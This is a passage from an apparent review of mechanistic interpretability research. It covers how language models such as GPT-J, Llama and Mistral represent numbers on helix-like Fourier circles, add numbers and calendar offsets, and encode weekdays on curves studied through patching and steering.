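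The brackets contain nine numbers, and each of the nine columns of the matrix C is a direction in activation space. The first term moves the activation along a line as a grows. Each cosine and sine pair is a Fourier feature, a circle with a period of 2, 5, 10 or 100. A line combined with one circle would make a helix, like the thread of a screw, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the full shape a generalised helix. The circle with period 2 is only two points, one for even numbers and one for odd, because its sine is zero for every whole number.

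Researchers took the periods 2, 5 and 10 from the strongest waves in GPT-J's activations for the first 360 numbers. They added a period of 100 partly because we write numbers in base 10. The wave with period 2 disappeared from this analysis when they included one more number, so their later interventions are better evidence for it.

### Working out 36 + 27

To add 36 and 27 with the helix, a model has to add their positions on each circle. The table lists these positions as fractions of a turn.

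| Period | 36 | 27 | Sum | What the sum's position means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | It ends in 3 or 8 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 7/10 | 3/10 (after a full turn) | It ends in 3 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 27/100 | 63/100 | It is close to 63, or to 163 |

Suppose the model then scores each candidate answer with a dot product on every circle, as the small networks do, and weights the circles equally. On a circle with period T, a candidate that differs from 63 by d scores cos(2πd/T).

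| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 62 and 64 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.998 | 1.12 |
| 53 and 73 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 163 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The circle with period 100 covers the range from 0 to 99, but on this circle 63 scores only 0.002 higher than its neighbours, a gap that a little noise could reverse. The three shorter circles raise the gap to 2.88. Only the period-100 circle separates 63 from 53 and 73, which end in the same digit. None of the four circles separates 63 from 163, so the model needs the line or a longer period to do that. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that many neurons in GPT-J affect the answer scores with a period of 200, which would be enough to separate 63 from 163.

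GPT-J's mistakes fit this calculation. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are 10 too low and 27.9% are 10 too high. A failure to carry would also make answers 10 too low, but these errors were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4's wrong answers to their sums were all off by a multiple of 10, although they couldn't examine its activations.

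Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested how well GPT-J could add with the line alone. They fitted a straight line to its activations for 0 to 99 and added numbers by adding their positions on it. The line fit closely, with an R² of 0.997, but was too imprecise for exact addition. For sums below 100, this method gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80%.

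### Does the model use the helix?

To test the helix formula, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched its fitted values into the models. For example, while a model worked on 51 + 27, they replaced its activation for 51 with the formula's value for 36 and measured how much the score of 63, the answer to 36 + 27, rose.

They compared the helix with the model's real activation for 36, with that activation's first nine principal components, and with two other formulas of similar size. One formula used the circles without the line, and the other used powers of a (a, a², a³ and so on). The table gives each method's average rise in GPT-J, at the layer where that method worked best, for addition and five other tasks.

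| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Powers of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solving x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

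For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the real activation, and the circles account for most of that. The helix still beat the principal components when Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the rest. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so the formula can't fit every arrangement of the numbers. The principal components did better on division, multiplication and the equation, so the activations must hold information about numbers that the helix misses.

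### From two helices to one

GPT-J has to combine the two numbers at the last token of the prompt, the equals sign, where it predicts the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced this in four steps:

1. The tokens for a and b each hold a helix.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few late attention heads, turn this helix into scores for the possible answers.

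GPT-J relies mostly on a small share of its attention heads and neurons to add. Patching 20 of its 448 attention heads had 84% of the effect of patching all of them. With about 1% of the neurons working normally and the rest held at their average, the model still got 80% of the prompts right. The inputs to these neurons rise and fall with a, b and a + b, at the same four periods as the helix. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs with values from a formula that combines these waves, the model kept about 75% of its performance.

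In this account, attention heads mostly move information and MLPs do the adding, whereas in the GPT-2 XL experiment, attention did much of the computation for the last digit. The two models differ in size and training, so both descriptions may be right.

The evidence is weakest for the third step. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J uses the clock algorithm, but they couldn't find the multiplications that its trigonometric identities require. A helix for a + b would fit the pizza algorithm just as well.

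The account also fits Llama 3.1 8B less well. The model has a helix for each input and got 98% of the sums right, against 80.5% for GPT-J, but the helix for a + b had less effect at the last token than it did in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama's gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two dot products, allow other methods of addition.

The same periods appear even when the number to add isn't in the prompt. Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, gave Llama 3 8B Instruct five examples such as "5→12" and "20→27", followed by a new number, so the model had to infer that it should add 7. Three of its 1,024 attention heads carry most of the information about which number to add. Each head represents it in six dimensions. Four are for the last digit, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and two are for the tens digit.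 Replacing the three heads' outputs with averages over all the added numbers reduced accuracy from 87% to 43%. Doing the same to random sets of three other important heads made almost no difference.

### One circle per digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, had proposed a slightly different code, with a separate circle for each digit. They trained probes on numbers up to 2,000 to place each digit on its circle. On unseen numbers, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes using most other bases got fewer than about 20% of numbers right, and probes using a single circle for the whole number got fewer than 1% right.

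They then tried to change a digit inside Llama 3 8B. For the prompt "375 + 0 =", they moved the activation to the opposite side of the tens circle, which should turn 7 into 2 and make the answer 325. This gave exactly the intended number in only 10% to 15% of cases, and a number close to it in about half. Editing along a straight line for the number's value worked less than 1% of the time. The digit circles therefore influence the answer, but the number is probably also represented in other ways.

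The circle for the tens digit is hard to tell apart from the helix's circle with period 100. The tens-digit circle places all the numbers from 30 to 39 at 0.3 of a turn, while the period-100 circle spreads them evenly from 0.30 to 0.39. A probe that turns the period-100 circle back by 0.045 of a turn and rounds to the nearest tenth reads every tens digit correctly, so success with digit probes doesn't show that a model stores separate digits.

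Errors also give evidence of how models represent numbers. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, as if it had misread one digit. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found a different pattern in multiplication. When Qwen3.5 2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one 92.7% of the time, against 44% by chance. One would expect this if the period-2 part of the code survives when the rest fails. But Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B showed no such effect, and the study examined only answers, not activations.

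### A wave is not always a usable circle

Many language models have the same periods in their number embeddings. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system it examined, including transformers, older recurrent networks and simple word embeddings. The same waves appear in counts of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

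A wave alone seems to be weak evidence of what a model has learned. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, on the same 10 billion tokens of text. Both had strong waves with period 10. But on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a linear probe for the last digit scored 85 on the transformer and close to 0 on the LSTM.

A wave depends only on the average activation for each last digit, while a probe has to separate individual numbers. Suppose a network stored each number up to 999 as a single value, its last digit plus B times the number formed by its other digits. If B is 0.001, then 374 becomes 4.037, and all the numbers that end in 4 lie between 4 and 4.1. If B is 1, then 374 becomes 4 + 37 = 41, and so does 365. The averages for neighbouring last digits differ by 1 in both cases, so the wave is equally strong, but in the second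 case a probe can no longer tell the last digit from the value.

The usable circles depend on the text around the numbers. Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, drawn in proportion to how often each number occurs. The waves remained, but probes on the transformer scored no better than chance.

The periods depend on the base in which numbers are written. When Fu and colleagues trained transformers on sums in base 15, probes could read the remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, compared with 2, 5 and 10 for models trained in base 10. In base 16, the probes did no better than chance. Fu and colleagues point out that a network can split the problem into two smaller circles in base 15 (3 × 5) or base 10 (2 × 5), but not in base 16, because 16 is a power of 2.

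### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) give a rival account in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They propose that language models add using many neurons that each apply a simple rule of thumb, or heuristic, rather than a general method. The neurons' combined effect is usually enough to pick out the right answer.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) covers sums, differences, products and quotients in Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, and describes Llama 3 8B in most detail. Patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, and that the MLPs at that token produce the answer. A linear probe could not read the answer from the last token before layer 16 of 32. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) also finds a change near layer 16, after which three-digit addition depends almost entirely on the last token.

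In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) are enough to produce correct answers. Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each of these neurons is active and found recognisable patterns. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Another pattern might cover all prompts in which the first number is even. The prompt 226 − 68 fits several such patterns at once, and each adds a little to the score of 158.

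They then checked whether these rules explain the model's answers:

- They compared each neuron with a list of possible rules, and counted a match if the neuron's most active prompts overlapped by at least 60% with those the rule covers. This matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.
- They switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on prompts that the rule covers fell by 29 points on average, from 95%, and by less on other prompts.
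- They switched off the neurons for all the rules that apply to a particular prompt. Accuracy fell far more than when they switched off as many neurons for rules that don't apply.

When Llama 3 8B gets a problem wrong, the matching neurons raise the score of the right answer less than they do when it gets a problem right. The mistakes don't come from a lack of rules, since the problems it got wrong had slightly more matching neurons. In Pythia, the rules developed gradually during training, and Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that the rules replaced an earlier method.

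In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, the researchers wrote the list of rules themselves after looking at the neurons, so a high match rate shows that the neurons have simple patterns but not that the model treats the patterns as separate rules. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) reports similar patterns in Llama 3.1 8B's attention, where each unit picks up numbers through several unrelated rules.

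### Do the two accounts conflict?

Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark largely describe the same neurons. If the input to a neuron is cos(2π(a + b − 3)/10), it is highest when the sum ends in 3, so Nikankin and colleagues would list the neuron as a rule for sums that end in 3. For Kantamneni and Tegmark, the same neuron responds to a position on the circle with period 10. A neuron with a long period is active over a range of sums, much like the neuron for results between 150 and 180.

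The main experiments therefore don't decide between the accounts. If a neuron responds to one part of a circle, switching it off should mainly hurt the sums that lie there, but we would expect the same if it applied a rule. And neurons that apply separate rules would still need information about a and b, which the helix could provide.

The bag-of-rules and helix accounts disagree about whether the neurons are coordinated. If the rules are unrelated, each neuron favours its own set of answers, and the sets need not fit together. On the helix account, neurons with the same period should cover different parts of one circle, and their outputs should add up to a vector whose angle represents the sum. *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports this kind of coordination in a group of 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the model where the helix account had looked weakest. This is good evidence that, at least in one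 important layer, seemingly separate heuristics for addition can be parts of a single calculation.

For other operations, the bag of heuristics is still the better description. In Llama 3 8B, roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation are not important for any of the other three. In GPT-J, the helix did worse than ordinary principal components on multiplication and division. Nobody has yet found a calculation with circles that explains how these models multiply.

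## Do language models work out dates by moving around the calendar circle?

A language model could work out which month comes six months after August in at least two ways. It could start at August on the circle of months and move halfway around, much as small networks do modular addition. Or it could treat August as the number 8, add 6 as it would in any other sum, and then convert 14 into February.

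Both methods give the right month, so correct answers can't show which one a model uses, but their intermediate results differ. For example, two months after January and three months after December are both March. Both questions lead to the same position on the calendar circle, but ordinary addition gives 3 and 15, which have different positions on some of the circles that models use for numbers. The table gives each position as a fraction of a turn.

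| Question | Calendar circle | Sum | Number circle, period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two months after January | 3/12 | 3 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 3/10 |
| Three months after December | 3/12 | 15 | 1/2 | 0 | 5/10 |

To tell the methods apart, researchers have to find where the model combines the month with the number of months to add (the offset) and check what it has computed there.

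### Changing which day the prompt names

The argument that language models work out dates by moving around the calendar circle comes from Engels and colleagues, who tested models on weekday and month arithmetic after discovering the circles. A typical weekday prompt was "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is". Combining seven days with offsets of one to seven gave 49 prompts, and the same design for months gave 144. They took the highest-scoring day or month as the model's answer.

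| Model | Weekdays correct, out of 49 | Months correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has circles for days and months but does no better than guessing on date questions, so having a circle isn't enough to answer them. Of Mistral's mistakes, 13 of 18 wrong weekdays and 17 of 19 wrong months were one step too early. A turn around the circle that stops slightly short would produce such errors, but so would a sum that is one too low.

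Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B also failed almost completely on plain modular sums such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)", which is the same problem as finding the day three days after Saturday if Monday is 0. Their success with dates therefore doesn't come from a general ability to do modular addition. They could be turning around a circle that exists only for days, or they could be adding normally and using a learned match between each sum and a day or month. Either method would fail on the plain version.

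To test whether the circle matters, Engels and colleagues changed it while the model was working on a prompt:

1. They collected the activations at the token for the day and reduced them to their first five principal components.
2. They fitted a linear probe, which they call a circular probe, that maps these five numbers to the day's ideal position on a circle.
3. In a prompt such as "Two days from Monday is", they set the position in the probe's plane to that of another day, such as Friday.
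4. They replaced everything else in the activation with its average over all the prompts.
5. They measured how far the score of the new answer, Sunday, rose above that of the old one, Wednesday.

The fourth step matters because models often hold the same information in several places. If the rest of the activation still indicated Monday, later layers could use that instead of the changed position on the circle. With the rest averaged out, the activation at that token contains no information about the day except the two coordinates in the plane. The patch also copies nothing from a real prompt about Friday, since it uses only the ideal point.

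In the early layers, this patch had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt that named the other day. It usually worked better than swapping the first five principal components, though the comparison is a little unfair because the swap left the rest of the original activation in place. The patch stopped working around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt.

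Engels and colleagues also moved the activation in layer 5 of Mistral to points inside and outside the circle, at 100 different angles. The angle largely determined the answer, as expected if the model uses the angle to determine the day.

The probe was fitted to only 49 prompts, so its plane might suit those prompts and little else. The plane that the researchers had found earlier by clustering sparse autoencoder entries provides a check, because they found it without using the task. In layer 8, patching in that plane left the new answer 2.01 points ahead of the old one on average, compared with 2.58 for the probe's plane. When they moved both planes to layer 6 without refitting them, the autoencoder's plane still gave a lead of 2.32 points, while the probe's left the two answers about level.

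These results are convincing evidence that the model uses the circle to identify the day given in the prompt. Engels and colleagues went further and described the circles as the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks, partly because of what they found at layer 25 of Mistral. The activations at the last token showed no obvious circle there, but after they subtracted the parts that depended only on the starting day or only on the offset, the remainder formed a clear circle ordered by the answer. They suggested that the model might use something like the clock or pizza algorithm. But a model that adds ordinary numbers and then converts the sum into a day could also end up with its answers on a circle.

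### Where the month meets the offset

*Arithmetic in the Wild* looks at the step in between. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about months, weekdays and hours on the 24-hour clock, with offsets of up to two full cycles. For comparison, they also gave it plain sums such as "6 + 8 =".

They located each piece of information with distributed alignment search, a method that learns a small subspace by trial and error. For a pair of prompts, it computes

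new activation = old activation + (other prompt's part in the subspace − old part in the subspace)

and adjusts the subspace until the model answers as if only one part of the question had changed. Suppose the prompts are "two months after April" and "six months after October". If the subspace holds the month, the swap should turn the first question into "two months after October", and the answer should change from June to December. Feucht and colleagues trained each subspace on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested it on 512 others.

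The offset reached the last token around layer 15, and the month by layer 18. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping eight dimensions changed the month as predicted in 93% of tests, and swapping another eight changed the offset in 97%. Just after that MLP, the success rate for swapping the month fell by about 80 percentage points. From then on, a different subspace held the answer, and swapping it worked in 85% of tests for months and 98% for weekdays. The answer to plain sums also appeared at this point. The MLP in layer 18 therefore seems to combine the two inputs in all four tasks.

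If this MLP rotated the month around the calendar circle, its output should lie on that circle. Feucht and colleagues looked for the circle with the same kind of circular probe that Engels and colleagues used. At the token that names the month or day, they found it throughout the model. At the last token, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had combined its inputs.

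The probes could have missed a circle in layer 18, because they searched only the first five principal components. Mistral's answer circle was not visible in those components until Engels and colleagues subtracted the effects of the inputs. Moving activations between calendar questions and plain sums is a stronger test, because it shows what the later layers can do with the result.

### Calendar questions that produce plain numbers

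Feucht and colleagues copied the contents of the answer subspace at layer 18 from a question such as "What month is six months after August?" and patched them into an unrelated plain sum. The patch should make the model produce a month, or perhaps the number 2, if it had already computed February, and 14 if it had computed 8 + 6.

After the patch, the model gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases and never answered with a month. That figure includes answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. Calendar sums never reach 100, so the model may not need to represent the hundreds digit when it works on dates. If so, the patch would not determine that digit.

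Questions with the same answer but different sums gave different numbers. When the answer was March, for example, a sum of 3 gave 3 and a sum of 15 gave 15. So at layer 18 the model still distinguishes cases that share a position on the calendar circle. This is the best evidence in either study that it has not worked out the answer by moving around that circle.

The patches also helped explain some of the model's mistakes. For example, Llama 3.1 8B gave the wrong month for "twenty months after October", but its activation contained the correct sum, 30. The patch revealed the correct sum for 63% of the month questions that the model answered wrongly. In many of these cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

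The reverse patch also worked. When Feucht and colleagues moved the result of "6 + 8 =" into a month question, the model tended to answer February. The patch succeeded at least 40% of the time on each of the three calendar tasks, and for months its success rate was about the same as the model's accuracy on ordinary questions with similar sums.

Weekdays fit this account less well. August is month 8, but Monday could be day 0, 1 or 2. Patching from weekday questions into plain sums gave numbers 4 higher than expected if Monday is 1, as if the model counted Monday as 5. In another experiment, the results were most consistent with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues call this "messy" and don't claim to understand how the model numbers the days. The evidence for base-10 addition is therefore clearer for months and hours than for weekdays.

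They also point to the model's accuracy on month questions, which was 100% when the sum was 12 or less, 68% when it was between 13 and 24, and 31% above that. If the model were moving around a circle, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January, because both are the same turn.

However, the size of this gap depends on the wording of the prompts and on how researchers score the answers. With the prompts that Engels and colleagues used, Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 month questions right, although 78 of the 144 ran past December. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, used the same month prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and measured 95% accuracy. Both studies compared only the model's scores for the twelve months. The difficulty of passing December fits the base-10 account, but it is weaker evidence than the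 patches.

### The neurons that do the adding

To study how the model adds the two numbers, Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain addition problems to find the Fourier features of the answer. The probes found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. When applied to calendar questions at layer 18, the same probes again found circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

They then steered the model with these directions. The sum in "four months after March" is 4 + 3 = 7, so moving the activation to the position of 6 on each circle should make the model answer June instead of July. Averaged over many prompts, this worked for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums, although the probes were not trained on calendar questions.

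To get this result, however, they had to make the circles ten times their natural size. Even then, steering worked well on the prompt "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". Goodfire, the company behind the study, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" in a shorter account, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026). Steering at this strength shows that these directions can control the answer, but the model may also rely on other information when the circles are their natural size.

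Switching off neurons doesn't require such unnatural activations. Feucht and colleagues searched the MLP of layer 18 for neurons whose output lay largely within the answer subspace for addition. They found 28, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. The table shows the model's accuracy when they set these neurons to zero, and when they set all the layer's other neurons to zero instead.

| Task | Normal | Without the 28 neurons | With only these 28 in layer 18 | Chance |
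|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two numbers up to 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months, offsets 1–12 | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays, offsets 1–7 | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours, offsets 1–24 | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

So the same few neurons are important for all four tasks, and they account for most of what the layer contributes. Accuracy stayed above chance without them, so the model has other ways of getting some answers right. Removing the neurons also lowered accuracy from 95% to 50% on reworded questions such as "Today is Monday. In three days, what day will it be?"

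Each neuron in a gated MLP multiplies two dot products. For questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons have one dot product that depends mainly on the starting hour and another that depends mainly on the offset. The clock algorithm needs products of this kind.

The neurons fall into groups, one for each period. A neuron in the group for period 10 responds the same way to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June (month 6) and seventeen hours after 16:00, because the two numbers end in 7 and 6 each time. Each neuron then adds an arrow to the plane for its period, and the arrow's length depends on how active the neuron is. For four hours after 18:00, the arrows in the period-10 plane add up to one that points towards 2, the last digit of 22.

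The short periods help to separate neighbouring answers, as they do in other sums. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two neurons in the period-2 group, probability moved from the correct month to the months on either side, whose sums have the opposite parity. So the model adds with the same circles it uses for numbers, and their periods come from base 10, not from the calendar.

The later paper *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) provides further support. Researchers trained Llama further on month questions with sums up to 24 to correct its errors. The base-10 circles at layer 18 became sharper, but circles with other periods did not. The extra training seems to have improved the model's existing method of addition rather than replacing it with movement around the calendar circle.

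### What the calendar circle is for

The results from the two sets of patches are consistent because the patches act on different stages of the calculation. Engels and colleagues changed the day at the token that names it and left the later steps to the model. Any method of finding the answer needs the starting day, so their patch would work whether the model then turned around the circle or added two numbers. Similarly, if a person reads 8 off a clock face and adds 6 on paper, moving the clock's hand would change the answer even though the sum is done on paper.

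A model can encode an input on a shape without using that shape to compute. Researchers can show that a shape encodes an input by changing the position on it and checking that the answer changes in the right way. To establish that the model computes with the shape, they also have to show that the intermediate results lie on it, or that the neurons that combine the inputs work with its coordinates. The calendar circle passes the first test in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. It fails the second in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model represents six months after August as 14 (8 + 6) at layer 18.

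Before layer 18, Llama 3.1 8B must therefore convert the month into a form in which August works like the number 8. The circle patches were most effective in early layers, which would leave many layers for this conversion.

The calendar circle appears again once the model has an answer. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied similar questions at layer 28 of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B. The average activations for the seven possible answers formed a loop in calendar order, and moving an activation along a curve through them moved the model's answer through the days in the same order. The output probabilities also formed a loop, because a model that favours Friday gives most of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday. This late circle influences the answer, but it appears ten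 layers after the sum, so it doesn't show how the model found the answer.

Haim and McNamee found the same division between early and late layers in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Shifting the activation of the starting month changed the answer in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, while shifting the activation of the last token towards another answer changed it in the last third. They did not test how the models do the addition, so Mistral and Qwen could still use a different method from Llama.

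Base-10 addition of dates has been shown in detail for only one model, and only for questions that count forwards. Feucht and colleagues did not test questions such as "What month is four months before July?" or "How many months are there from July to September?". They also did not study how the model turns a sum such as 14 into February. Its accuracy falls as the sums get larger, so it may have learned which numbers go with which months instead of a general rule for taking remainders.

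The model could still use the calendar circle in that last step. If later layers place the sum directly on the circle of months, 14 lands on the same point as 2, so the model needs no separate rule for wrapping around the year. The timing fits, since the answer circle appears at layers 22 to 25, soon after the addition. Patching sums of 2, 14 and 26 into month questions and tracking when their activations merge would show whether the model uses the circle to reach February.

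## Do positions between two days mean anything to the model?

A smooth curve through the seven average weekday activations includes points between the days. A point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday could represent the midnight between them, uncertainty about which of the two days is meant, or nothing.

Gupta and colleagues call the belief that positions between two days have a meaning the continuous manifold assumption. Whether it holds affects whether the circle is better described as one feature or several. Chris Olah described a circle as one multidimensional feature because it is continuous. Without continuity, seven one-dimensional features arranged in a circle would be almost as good a description.

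### Early Monday and late Monday

Engels and colleagues noticed that their first plots had nothing between neighbouring days, so they wrote phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" for all seven days and recorded Mistral 7B's activations at layer 30. In the plane where the seven days vary most, the early version of each day lay closer to the day before, and the late version closer to the day after. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

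Their definition of a multidimensional feature doesn't require continuity, but they note that points between the days would lower the mixture index and make the circle look more like a representation of time. But the only evidence is a plot. They did not compare these shifts with those caused by phrases unrelated to time, or test whether the shifts affect what the model writes.

### Matching curves in activations and answers

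Wurgaft and colleagues made a stronger case by comparing the shape of the activations with the shape of the model's answers. For weekdays, they worked in four steps:

1. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32.
2. They reduced the activations to 64 dimensions with PCA and averaged those with the same correct answer, which gave seven points.
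3. They fitted a periodic cubic spline, a closed curve made of smoothly joined pieces that passes exactly through every point.
4. They fitted a second curve to the outputs. Each output was a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words.

Distances between outputs use the square roots of the probabilities:

d(p, q) = √( Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² / 2 )

This is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs that don't overlap. An output with all its probability on Tuesday is 1 away from an output with all its probability on Wednesday, and 0.54 away from one split evenly between the two days.

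Wurgaft and colleagues then checked whether distances along the activation curve are proportional to distances along the output curve. They did the same for months, and for letters and ages, which form open curves. The table shows the correlations for distances along the activation curve and for straight-line distances between activations, and how far the outputs strayed from the output curve when the researchers steered the model.

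| Task | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying when steered along the curve | Straying when steered in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations provide little evidence about positions between days. Wurgaft and colleagues included such positions, but they took them from the two fitted curves, not from the model. A correlation of 0.99 means that the seven days are spaced in similar proportions in the activations and in the answers.

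The steering results do come from the model. For every pair of days, Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one day's average to the other's in 50 steps and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. When they steered along the curve, which they call manifold steering, the probability moved through the days in order, for instance from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they steered in a straight line, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint an unrelated word was sometimes more likely than any day.

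The comparison slightly favours manifold steering, which follows the curve, because this method changed only the 64 PCA dimensions and kept the rest of each prompt's activation, while straight-line steering replaced the whole activation. That replacement may have caused some of the straying with straight-line steering.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, choosing a smooth path of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line. For weekdays, the resulting path lay much closer to the activation curve (an R² of 0.77, against 0.42 for the straight line).

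### Why seven separate points would give the same result

Transitions can be ordered even if the positions between days mean nothing to the model. Only four layers remain after layer 28, so suppose for simplicity that they score each day by the dot product of the current position with that day's position. Suppose also that the seven days lie on the bent loop (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ). The table gives the scores halfway from Tuesday to Friday.

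| Day | Halfway along the loop | Halfway along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday and Thursday | 1.52 | −0.36 |
| Tuesday and Friday | −0.68 | 0.86 |
| Monday and Saturday | −0.85 | 0.06 |
| Sunday | 0 | −1.12 |

On the straight line, Tuesday and Friday have the highest scores, so the answer jumps from one to the other. On the loop, Wednesday and Thursday have the highest scores, as in the manifold steering results. Seven fixed points and a simple scoring rule produce both patterns, even if no text leads to an activation between the points.

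Other paths work besides the fitted curve. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to find paths on the same four tasks, using distances between outputs and no labels for individual prompts. Its paths kept the outputs closer to natural ones than the fitted curve did for weekdays and months, but not for letters and ages. The paper claims only that a useful approximation to a smooth manifold can be learned, not that a true one exists, because its data are finite and clustered. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, which also found smooth changes in output between Wednesday and Thursday, describes the word "manifold" as partly convention and "partly hope".

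### Activation plateaus

Researchers can test whether the model itself distinguishes positions between days by changing an activation early in the network, where many layers have yet to process it. Earlier experiments found that small changes there often have little effect on a language model's output.

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the last token, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". It blends the two prompts' activations after the first layer, moving from one to the other in small steps. The output barely changed at first, jumped around the middle, then barely changed again. The flat stretches are called activation plateaus. For similar endings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed steadily.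 Untrained models had no plateaus, and the jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models.

In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) found that the plateaus in GPT-2 Large became flatter with more layers between the change and the point where they measured its effect. The plateaus disappeared when they held the MLP outputs constant, but holding attention outputs constant made little difference.

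These findings suggest a test for weekdays, which is to move the model's activation around the ring at an early layer. If the model has seven separate states, the effect should stay flat near each day and jump between days. If it treats the ring as a continuous scale, the effect should grow steadily.

### Seven steps around the ring

Gupta and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They used 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train.", each with all seven days, and fitted a spline through the seven averages as Wurgaft and colleagues had done. They then changed the activation at the day's token to

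new activation = old activation + (point on the curve − average for the day in the sentence)

and measured the effect at the full stop. They chose these sentences because questions about days push the model to answer with a day, which could itself create seven separate results. Day names received 74% of the probability after the questions but only 2% after the sentences.

When Gupta and colleagues made the change in layer 2 of Llama, the output moved in steps, changing little near each day and rapidly between days. The same change in layer 28 gave a much smoother curve. The contrast between days and gaps grew from layer to layer, so it develops inside the network and not only in the final choice of a word. The steps also appeared when they changed the day's token in layer 2 using the questions from Wurgaft and colleagues.

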